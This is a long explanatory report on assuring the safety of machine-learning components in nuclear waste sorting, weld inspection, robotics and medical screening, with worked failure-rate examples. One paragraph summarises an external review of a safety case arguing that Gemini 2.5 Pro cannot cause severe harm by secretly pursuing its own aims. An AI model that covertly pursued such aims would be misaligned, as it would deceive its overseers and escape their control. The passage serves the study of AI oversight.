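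- AI that is difficult to monitor would follow, but only where the consequences of failure are tolerable, for example because the plant has a safe state to fall back on.
- Safety-critical AI would come last, under tight restrictions on its design and use.

In Adelard's judgement, the nuclear industry is still at an early point in the first phase of the research programme needed for all this.

### The nuclear regulator's sandbox

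ONR has also tried the approach on real proposals in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a design together before anyone asks for permission to use it. ONR ran the sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services brought proposals for handling waste, while Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station brought proposals for inspecting welds. In workshops, the participants drafted mock safety arguments and looked for missing evidence. Every proposal used a model that performs one task, learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it goes into service.

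ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) reports that the regulators found no fundamental reason why the designs would be incompatible with the existing rules. ONR adds that this finding is not a formal regulatory position and that meeting the safety requirements will depend on the detailed design.

All the proposals rely on defence in depth, meaning that several independent protections must all fail before anyone is harmed. ONR expects the wider system to protect against AI failures, partly because AI can fail less predictably than traditional software. In some of the proposals, other steps in the work already limited the consequences of an AI error.

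**Sorting solid waste.** British nuclear sites separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste, which is less radioactive and cheaper to dispose of. The danger is misconsignment, or sending waste to a disposal route not permitted to take it. Workers now identify particular items by eye, and the process also includes gamma radiation checks. ONR reports that this process achieves zero misconsignment errors but does not say over how many items. The proposed system replaces the visual step with a learned classifier, which currently detects about 80% of the items. A gamma detector that uses no AI then verifies the radioactivity of "the AI-identified items". The system is meant to identify items faster while keeping misconsignment at zero.

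**Measuring sludge.** Operators need to know how runny a waste sludge is before they decide how far to fill a storage skip. In the proposed system, a camera films drops of sludge, a neural network traces the outline of each drop as it changes shape, and established formulas turn the deformation into an estimate of the sludge's strength. The system gives the operator this estimate, and a qualified person decides how much sludge to put in the skip.

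The preliminary target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. This is less lax than it sounds, because a majority of three measurements is more reliable than one. If each drop had an independent 90% chance of a correct result, at least two would be correct in 97% of sets, or in about 90% of sets if the chance were 80%. However, three drops from one batch filmed under the same lamp are unlikely to be independent, and ONR does not say what share of sets must meet the target. The training data do not exist yet. The developers will probably make them on a test rig by dropping materials whose properties they already know.

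**Reading weld radiographs.** A flawed weld can leak radioactive material, so radiographers examine X-ray-like images of welds for pores, wormholes and places where the metal has not fused. The proposed system uses one learned component to separate clear images from those with defects, and another to separate acceptable defects from actionable ones. A radiographer reviews every image flagged as having an actionable defect, but only a sample of the others. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence.

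The two components have to meet that target together. They catch an actionable defect only if the first doesn't clear its image and the second judges its severity correctly. If each step handled 90% of such defects correctly, the pair would catch only 81%. Each needs about 95% to reach 90% overall. The developers have also trained and tested the models without any images of normal welds, so the tests can measure how many defects the models miss but not how often they would flag a sound weld.

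The interest comes from the expected savings. ONR cites savings of about £20 million for a typical new power station from the weld system, £100 million to £500 million from the sludge system, and more than £400 million if sites across the country's nuclear clean-up programme adopt automatic sorting.

Whatever the savings, UK operators are legally required to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR wants them to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the plant. Operators can count keeping workers away from radiation as a benefit, but they must also count new risks, such as a classifier putting waste in the wrong category.

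When an AI's reliability is uncertain, ONR considers it prudent to start with strict controls and relax them as operating experience accumulates. For example, a waste site might measure every item at first and reduce the checks only after counting the classifier's errors. ONR advises companies to plan for this from the outset, because it is hard to add an extra detector later if the plant has no room for one.

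### One barrier or two?

Whether the gamma detector makes up for a classifier that finds only 80% of the items depends on which items reach the detector.

Suppose that 1,000 hazardous items enter the line and the classifier flags 800 of them. If the gamma detector measures only flagged items, the other 200 never reach it and are treated as harmless waste, so at least 20% of the hazards get through however good the detector is. The detector can confirm correct flags and remove false alarms, but if it can overrule the classifier and wrongly clears 1% of the 800, another eight hazards get through.

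Now suppose the gamma detector measures everything, misses 1% of hazards and can divert an item without the classifier's agreement. A hazard then passes only if both miss it. That happens to 1% of the classifier's 200 misses, which is two items, or 0.2% of the total.

ONR's description could also mean that everything goes to the intermediate-level route by default, and the classifier picks out items that look suitable for the cheaper one. The 20% that it fails to pick would then stay on the expensive route, where they do no harm. A hazard would reach the cheaper route only if the classifier wrongly picked it and the gamma detector wrongly cleared it. If the classifier wrongly picked 5% of hazards, about one in 2,000 would get through.

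| Arrangement | Hazards that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 200 |
| Gamma detector measures only the items picked as hazardous, and never errs | 200 |
| The same, but it wrongly clears 1% of them | 208 |
| Gamma detector measures everything, and either device can divert an item | 2 |
| Classifier picks items to leave the hazardous route, and the gamma detector measures those | 0.5 |

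The 80% comes from ONR, but the detector's 1% and the classifier's 5% are invented. ONR does not give the gamma detector's miss rate or say whether the detector also measures items the classifier does not pick, though the phrase "AI-identified items" suggests that it does not. It also does not say whether the "specific items" are the hazardous ones or where unpicked items go. If the picked items are the hazardous ones, the design cannot come close to zero misconsignment with an 80% classifier. If they are candidates for the cheaper route, the 80% mostly measures how much money the system saves.

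The answer would also change the classifier's usage level in TR 5469. If a hazard escapes whenever the classifier fails to pick it, the classifier is part of the safety function and belongs at level A1. If an adequate gamma detector measures everything regardless of the classifier's decision, the classifier can probably move down to level C.

The figure of two items in 1,000 assumes that the classifier and the gamma detector fail independently, and a common cause of failure would raise it. For example, a radioactive source inside a thick steel casing might look like ordinary scrap to the camera, while the steel absorbs much of its gamma radiation. In the worst case, all ten hazards that the detector misses are among the classifier's 200 misses, so ten pass instead of two. Ten is the maximum as long as the detector measures every item and its 1% miss rate is correct. A good second barrier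 thus limits the damage from a common cause, which the six similar cameras on the freight train could not do.

However, the 1% may not be correct for every kind of waste. Plutonium emits mainly alpha particles, which a plastic bag can stop, and only weak gamma rays. A detector that finds 99% of ordinary intermediate-level items could do much worse on plutonium-contaminated ones.

The two barriers also rely on the same mechanism to move the waste. If the flap sends 0.5% of flagged items the wrong way, about five in every 1,000 hazards get through even though at least one sensor detected them. That is more than twice the number that neither sensor detects. Checking whether the protections are independent therefore means examining every step until the item reaches the container.

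### Sorting mixed waste at Oldbury

Operators could test these arrangements on Auto-SAS, a system Britain is building for the former Oldbury nuclear power station in South Gloucestershire. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which is responsible for cleaning up the country's old nuclear sites, announced the project in June 2025 and is to spend up to £9.5 million on it over four years. The engineering companies AtkinsRéalis and Createc will deliver it. Several sensors will categorise waste from the site's vaults, and robot arms will then pick up each item and send it down the low-level or intermediate-level route.

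The system has not yet handled radioactive waste, according to the published timetable. The first phase runs until August 2027 and will produce a fully working system in an environment without radioactive material. A demonstration with real waste at Oldbury will follow. In World Nuclear News' *UK looks to robots to assist in waste management tasks*, the NDA calls the project a stepping-stone to the routine use of autonomous systems.

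Sorting waste by hand is hazardous, so sites currently treat all mixed waste as intermediate-level or plutonium-contaminated. Viewed as a classifier, this policy produces a huge number of false alarms and almost no misses. Automatic sorting can save money only by moving some of that waste to a cheaper route, and each item it moves adds a chance of misconsignment. The NDA expects the machine to categorise waste more accurately, and overall it may well do so, but under the present policy almost every error is a safe one that puts waste in a higher category than necessary.

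The Oldbury system could keep much of that protection by leaving an item on the intermediate-level route unless a radiation measurement clears it. The announcement does not say whether it will do this, or whether an instrument separate from the robot's sensors will check each item.

### When cutting the power creates a hazard

Fences, light curtains and emergency stops protect people by stopping the machine. For a belt or a fixed arm, this usually means cutting the power. But a walking robot falls over if it loses power, and the fall can injure someone.

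Ding and colleagues studied this problem in August 2026 with a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot. It picked up and put down a one-inch cube beside a conveyor, in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain covered the open side. When anything broke the curtain, including the robot itself, a certified safety controller sent a stop command by radio. Software on the robot then signalled the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill on its feet.

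The researchers could assess this chain by established methods up to the point where the command leaves the controller. In Siemens' conventional emergency stop, the next link is the pair of contactors, with a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour. In the humanoid, the next link is a radio receiver program on an ordinary computer, followed by the manufacturer's balancing software. Nobody has established a failure rate for either, so the safety function as a whole has no established rate. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because conventional protection assumes that a machine without power is harmless. They do not claim a safety integrity level for the complete system.

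A harder stop is not always safer, because the robot can tip over if it brakes too abruptly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first. The researchers interrupted the communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the idea works, but 12 trials are too few to learn much about rare falls. The researchers left the full stopping-distance measurements and the rate of needless stops for a later study.

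The stopping time also determines where the light curtain can go. The usual rule assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and requires the hazard to stop before the person reaches it. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, almost all of it from the part of the chain that nobody can yet certify. A person covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. If the radio link used the full 192 milliseconds that its settings allow, the distance would be about 2 metres. The distance needed is longer still, because the rule adds an allowance for a hand or arm reaching through the beams and a humanoid can also walk toward the person.

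The robot also has a lidar sensor that makes it stop for obstacles. The researchers left this function out of their safety argument because nobody has established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the robot. This fits the approach of relying on conventional devices for safety, but the light curtain can only signal the robot to stop, and the robot's own software still has to stop it.

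ISO/IEC repeats the established order of priorities, which puts a safer basic design first, then guards, then warnings to users. A fixed arm could move a one-inch cube beside a conveyor and, unlike a legged robot, would not fall over. If the job needs legs, a barrier beyond the reach of a falling robot would protect people whatever caused the fall.

### When no conventional sensor can do the job

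The main objection to conventional protection is that some tasks require a machine to recognise what something is. A light curtain detects a broken beam and a scale measures weight, but neither can tell a person from a load. A palletising cell needs to let full pallets out and stop when a worker comes in, but a curtain that treats both alike halts the line at every pallet. In a warehouse aisle that people share with robots, or on open railway track, there may be nowhere to put a fence. If only a learned detector can make the distinction, excluding it from the safety function could leave people with less protection.

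ISO/IEC and Adelard both accept part of this objection. ISO/IEC describes a technical "supervisor" that approves or rejects the AI's decisions, but says one is sometimes not feasible, for example when the decisions are highly complex. Adelard also recognises that conventional technology cannot realistically monitor some AI components. It suggests that a simpler learned model, such as a decision tree whose reasoning people can follow, could veto a more capable model's unsafe decisions. However, if both models learned from the same images, they may share blind spots, so the veto needs the same test for common-cause failures as any other second barrier.

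Defenders of conventional protection reply that engineers can often rearrange the work so that the machine no longer has to recognise a person. Pallets can leave through a tunnel too low for someone to walk through. Extra sensors can suspend the light curtain for a few seconds when an object with the length and speed of a pallet arrives, although a worker walking close behind the pallet may get in too. The arm can stay still while people load the cell, or move so slowly and weakly that contact does not injure them. A learned detector can still slow the arm early, provided that people remain adequately protected when it fails.

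The reply is convincing for most factory cells, where the owner controls the layout and can stop the machine without creating another danger, though rearranging the work takes up floor space and production time. It also holds for waste when an instrument can measure the radiation directly. It is much weaker for weld radiographs, because someone or something has to interpret the image, and for open track, where the train must recognise an obstacle from a distance.

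In those cases engineers can reduce how often the learned component's decision matters, but they cannot remove it from the safety function because it has no substitute. According to ONR's summary of research it commissioned, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but a wide range of nuclear applications is possible if operators combine AI with other technology. ONR now also sees signs that a suitable design of the whole system may make an adequate safety demonstration possible for some applications.

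## Judging the whole argument in a safety case

The safety of the waste-sorting system in ONR's 2026 sandbox depends on how its parts connect, so an assessor cannot judge it from the classifier's 80% detection rate alone, or from the fact that a gamma detector follows the classifier.

Other machines have the same problem. The Australian palletiser's fence had a gap, and the freight train's low miss rate assumes that its six cameras fail independently. Supporters of the safety case want developers to state conditions such as a fence without gaps or independent camera failures as claims, and to back each one with evidence. An assessor can then check these conditions as well as the fence and the miss rate.

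Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, in a notation used throughout *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The top box holds a claim, such as "the detector satisfies its safety requirements in this plant". Smaller claims below support it, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. Boxes at the side record the setting and the assumptions. If an assumption is false, an assessor can follow the lines to see which claims depend on it.

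*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend an assurance case for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste management. Guidance for aviation is less settled. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a NASA report called the assurance case the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but EASA's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention it.

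In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) asked six regulatory and assurance bodies in Britain what evidence they would expect for an autonomous robot. The bodies cover workplaces, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment. Their answers included explicit assumptions, tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, and a safety case that starts early in the design.

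### AMLAS for one sorting robot

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Its six stages run alongside development, and each adds a branch to the argument. Paterson and colleagues demonstrate it on a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

A sorting robot can go through the same stages. A hypothetical robot picks pressurised cans out of low-level radioactive waste before a compactor crushes the rest. A can left on the belt may burst in the compactor and throw contaminated dust at nearby workers.

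During scoping, the developers describe the robot, its surroundings and the detector's role. They then give the detector a safety requirement that does not mention machine learning. Suppose 500 cans arrive each year and the plant tolerates one reaching the compactor, or 2 in 1,000. If the arm fails to remove 1 in 1,000 of the cans it reaches for, the detector may miss another 1 in 1,000. The detector must therefore find 99.9% of cans, early enough for the arm to reach them, and locate them to within perhaps 2 centimetres. If workers empty the reject bin by hand, the requirement must also limit false alarms, because each needless pick exposes the workers to more waste.

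**Machine-learning requirements.** The developers then turn the safety requirement into something they can measure on a model, which is easy to get wrong. In the stop-sign example, the safety requirement is to detect a sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. Paterson and colleagues translate this, together with limits on false alarms and position errors, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score summarises performance over all thresholds. A detector that finds nine signs in ten with no false alarms, and cannot find the tenth at any threshold, scores 0.90, so it would pass the test even though it cannot reach the required 95%.

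AMLAS should catch this, because developers must show, by expert review or simulation, that a model meeting the new requirement also meets the original one. For the sorting robot, it would be simpler to state the requirement as a miss rate at the operating point. The developers also list the conditions under which the requirement must hold, such as dents in the can, plastic sheeting over it, poor light and dirt on the lens.

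**Data.** The training and test images must have four qualities.

| Quality | Stop-sign detector | Sorting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show signs found on UK roads | Images resemble those from the camera above the belt and show this site's waste |
| Accuracy | Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Each box contains the whole can, even under plastic sheeting |
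| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code appears equally often | Rare kinds of can appear often enough to learn |
| Completeness | Images cover each viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Images cover each viable combination of dents, sheeting, light and lens dirt |

Covering every combination of conditions takes a lot of work. The stop-sign detector has 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. The sorting robot would have 81 if it had four conditions at three levels each. The stop-sign team has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. The safety case then needs evidence that the synthetic rain is realistic enough.

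During model learning, the team trains many candidate models, records the reason for each design decision and tests the candidates on images it kept out of training. If several meet the requirements, the team must decide how many extra false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, and choose a model on that basis.

In verification, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on images that played no part in its development. They deliberately include a larger share of hard cases than the belt carries, such as crushed cans under dirty plastic in dim light, so the argument must not treat the miss rate on these images as the rate to expect on the belt. They might also add increasing amounts of lens dirt to the images until the model no longer meets its requirement, then compare that amount with how much dirt builds up on the lens between cleanings. Mathematical proof can sometimes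 show that small changes to an image will not alter the result, but the techniques cannot yet handle many of the large networks used in industry.

**Deployment.** The computer beside the belt may run a compressed version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The team also checks that the camera and software match what the developers assumed. It plans how to monitor the detector in use and what the robot should do if performance drops, such as stopping the belt.

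Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, an emergency brake for cars and software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues regard these uses as some evidence that the method is applicable, but list basic open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements. The method was designed for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as an example, but leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

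### From the classifier to the whole machine

A sorting robot can let a can through even when its detector is right. For example, a can might slip from the arm back onto the belt while the robot's software still records it as held. The detector's test results would not reveal this problem. Clinical use of software for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a similar hazard that the designers had not identified. The software could correctly classify tissue as cancerous but mark too little of it on the tissue map.

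York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole machine. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative method for systems that make decisions without direct human control in complex but known settings. In its eight stages, developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, write a concept of safe operation and turn that concept into requirements. They then justify the design, deal with potentially hazardous failures, plan for situations outside the intended context and verify the complete system.

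SACE differs most from older hazard analysis in its second stage. At each decision the machine can make, the team compares the real state of the world with the machine's estimate of it, and asks what each available action would lead to. The slipped can is an example of a mismatch between the two. The team uses AMLAS at the fourth stage, when a requirement applies to a learned component.

### A robotic glovebox for nuclear material

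Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, tried SACE on a robotic glovebox. Technicians use an ordinary glovebox, a sealed container, to handle radioactive samples. A research programme at the UK Atomic Energy Authority was already testing a modified one with two robot arms, intended for low-activity samples. The team imagined adding AI that would use cameras to find a sample, then cut, clean and package it.

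In one hazardous scenario, an arm carrying an object collides with its own mounting frame. This could damage the frame and breach the sealed box, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame while it moves. In another, the arm grips a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could damage the object or spread contamination inside the box, so the arm must ensure that it has the right tool before it grips. The first requirement may depend on learned vision, in which case AMLAS would apply. A simple electrical contact could probably satisfy the second.

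The safety case is far from finished, as the team had completed only two of the eight stages when it wrote the paper. The team had also cut the scope to four tasks: moving to a destination, gripping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. So far, the safety case traces each scenario to a requirement, and the team preferred preventing a hazardous event to limiting the damage. The safety case includes no test results for the AI and does not conclude that the glovebox is safe.

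The most useful results are the problems the team reported. The team expects an AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. SACE requires developers to validate the output of every stage but gives no specific guidance on how, so the team relied on peer review to decide whether its list of hazardous scenarios was complete. The team also concluded that developers can't apply SACE once the hardware is fixed, although its own project had hardware constraints from the start and it expects most nuclear projects to have them too.

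The team found that in many cases ordinary automation, following predefined steps, could easily replace the autonomous decisions. AI could even make a robust process less safe. The trial was not independent, because two of the six authors work at York, including Richard Hawkins, who led the writing of the SACE guidance.

### The regulators' 2023 pilot

A robotic glovebox was also one of two test cases in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, which the two regulators ran with industry in 2023. This version would process highly radioactive material. Either a person would steer the arms while the AI resisted dangerous movements, or the AI would do the work while a person supervised remotely.

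Adelard wrote a mock safety case to focus the discussion. Its top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Two further claims supported it: that the requirements are sufficient, and that the system meets them initially and will continue to meet them.

The participants did not think anyone could yet make a numerical reliability claim for the AI component, and they worried that trying to would encourage the wrong behaviour. The report recommends assuming a failure probability of 1 for the AI wherever a failure could have significant consequences, until there are better ways to assess its uncertainty. For the glovebox, the key change would be a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. Other options were a weaker arm and a non-AI system that checks each movement. The participants also wanted the algorithm locked, and advised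 operators to assume that the training data are inadequate whenever they move the system to a new job. The regulators stress that none of this is a formal regulatory position.

The failure probability of 1 is hard to reconcile with AMLAS. In the sorting plant, it would mean assuming that all 500 cans reach the compactor each year. The main claim would again rest on conventional protection, in this case a casing that can contain a burst, and the 99.9% detection rate would contribute nothing to it. The detector's evidence would still matter for ALARP, because fewer bursts mean less risk.

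A strong container also protects against only some errors. It keeps radioactive material in when the arm hits the wall, but it does not stop a misidentified sample from leaving in the wrong package. Mulvana and colleagues excluded the removal of items from the glovebox because they did not consider it feasible with current technology, so their safety case does not yet cover the stage where that error would matter most.

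### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

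In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a large amount of paperwork that declared the aircraft safe when it clearly was not. The causes he named included obscure language, a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only whether the process had been followed. He called the result "paper safety" and had earlier recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

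Renaming a safety case does not stop its authors from looking for evidence that supports a conclusion they already hold. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms made by Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case without it. AMLAS seems vulnerable too, because its templates contain claims such as "the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient", and developers fill in the evidence beneath them. Independent verification is a partial defence, but it still needs someone who wants to disprove the claim.

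Leveson suggested that industry favours safety-case regulation for commercial reasons. Wilkinson, who defends it, replied on the US Chemical Safety Board's website that compliance was neither cheap nor easy and made companies take much more responsibility for managing risk. That answers the suspicion about motives, but a safety case can still be wrong even if it was expensive to produce.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all at York, reject the criticism that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They add that nobody has established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either. This is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but their supporters still have no evidence that writing one prevents accidents.

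It is also hard to say how confident a reader should be in a finished argument. Suppose a case rests on 20 claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each. The chance that all 20 hold is 36% if the claims are independent, and 95% if they are either all true or all false. The true figure could be anywhere in between, and the 95% is itself a judgement. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) examined the proposed methods for such calculations and reported little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

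### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

Recent work tries to make refutation a standard part of assessing a safety case. A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim in the case. For the claim that the sorting robot finds 99.9% of cans, one defeater is "unless the can is inside an opaque bag". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that teams document defeaters poorly, which makes it easier to game an audit and project false confidence. Drawing on 46 papers, it proposes a standard card for each defeater. The card records who raised the doubt and why, which part of the system it affects, how serious it is, what the team did about it and what risk remains. Rejected doubts stay on file so that a later reviewer can disagree with the rejection. The researchers have tried the cards on two example systems, but have not yet studied whether other people find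 more errors with them.

Outside reviewers have less reason to want the claim to succeed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of a published argument that Google DeepMind's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They mapped how harm could occur before accepting the developer's account, checked every step for defeaters and built rival arguments for the opposite conclusion. The same method would also work for a safety case about a sorting line.

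They found that the safety case did not define "severe harm" or describe the complete system, and that no hazard analysis had been published with it. They also disputed its premise that causing severe harm within a company requires exceptional stealth. Software errors have caused major damage without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error during 45 minutes of trading cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

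The review is good evidence that a clearly written argument helps outsiders find its weak points. It also supports NASA's doubts about measuring confidence, because two reviewers who used a formal theory to weigh the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The whole review took about four person-months, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small maker of sorting machines. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes giving some of this work to a language model, asking it to list a case's flaws and then the defeaters for particular claims. That could produce doubts for a person to investigate with little labour, but a model's failure to find any would be weak evidence that the case is sound.

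A safety case that withstands criticism can still go out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional cases assume a stable design, but an AI model's supplier may make changes that the system owner can't control. They propose updating the case with each round of testing, having a government body or accredited third party check it, and keeping every approved version in a registry. A sorting robot with a locked classifier avoids most of this problem until someone retrains the classifier.

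The definition of "acceptably safe" in the top claim must come from outside the argument, as the definition of "severe harm" did, because reviewing the argument cannot supply it. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest that developers could set the acceptable number of missed signs by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver.

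## Requiring the machine to match the people it replaces

Even careful people sometimes make mistakes when they sort waste, pack medicines or read scans. A comparative standard allows a machine to take over a job if it does no more harm than the people who do it now.

The main argument for this standard is that society already lets those people do the work. Suppose hand sorters miss 5% of the hazardous items on a belt and a machine misses 4%. If a regulator forbids the machine because it should miss only 1 in 20 million, the hand sorters will go on missing 5%. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the US association of state highway safety offices, made a similar complaint about driverless cars in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He said that for years people expected the cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills many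 thousands.

Delaying a machine that is safer than people therefore leads to injuries, although nobody can identify which ones it would have prevented. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they drove a little over 4 million miles a week. If that is right, a one-year ban at that scale would have led to about 45 more such crashes.

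A machine that only matches people can still be worth having, because it may keep workers away from radiation or free them for other work. Counting injuries with the machine and without it also avoids much of the guesswork in the robot-cell calculation, such as estimating how often people enter the cell or whether they can jump clear.

### Testing for "no worse"

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a machine is not unacceptably worse than the people it replaces. Before the trial, its designers fix a margin, the largest deterioration they would accept. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The machine passes only if the whole interval stays within the margin. Finding no significant difference between the machine and people is not enough, because small trials often fail to detect a real difference.

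Take a recycling plant that removes lithium batteries from waste before a shredder can crush them and start a fire. The designers set a margin of 1 percentage point, then send 5,000 batteries past the workers and another 5,000 past the machine. The workers miss 250 and the machine misses 240. If *w* and *m* are the two miss rates and *n* is the number of batteries in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately

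(*m* − *w*) ± 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *w*(1 − *w*)/*n*)

The machine could therefore be anywhere from 1.0 point better to 0.6 points worse, yet it passes. The table also shows a smaller and a larger trial.

| Batteries in each group | Workers miss | Machine misses | Difference, in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 48 (4.8%) | −0.2 (−2.1 to +1.7) | Fails |
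| 5,000 | 250 (5.0%) | 240 (4.8%) | −0.2 (−1.0 to +0.6) | Passes |
| 50,000 | 2,500 (5.0%) | 2,700 (5.4%) | +0.4 (+0.1 to +0.7) | Passes |

The machine in the smallest trial has the same miss rate as the one in the middle row, but 1,000 batteries are too few to rule out a difference of more than a point. The data show that the machine in the largest trial is worse than the workers, but it passes because the difference is within the margin.

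Statistics cannot determine the margin, so someone has to decide how many more missed batteries are acceptable. At a plant that receives 5,000 batteries a year, a margin of one percentage point would allow 50 more into the shredder each year. Small losses can also add up if the plant tests each new machine against the previous one. Ten successive machines, each half a point worse than the last, could all pass trials of the largest size while the miss rate rose from 5% to 10%. The plant can prevent this by comparing every new machine with the original workers' miss rate.

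### The Swedish mammography trial

One of the largest tests of this kind is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. Commercial software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

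The researchers first checked that the new arrangement did not find fewer cancers than double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, the new arrangement found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for double reading.

The main outcome, interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round. They include both tumours that the programme missed and tumours that nobody could have seen at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-read the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists found visible signs in 37.

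The MASAI margin was 20%, so the interval-cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), except the number of cancers found at screening, which comes from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

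| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI arrangement passed. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the result, since the data are also consistent with an 18% rise, or about 17 more interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group.

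The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. With the same interval-cancer rate as double reading, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group's total was about 1.2 per 1,000 higher. Some of these extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the trial, and finding them early may have helped, but others might never have made the women ill. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

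A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, so the trial supports replacing the second reader for most women but not replacing radiologists altogether. The trial's results already include any harm caused by AI advice misleading a radiologist.

### A fixed threshold for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for diabetic damage to the retina, which can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

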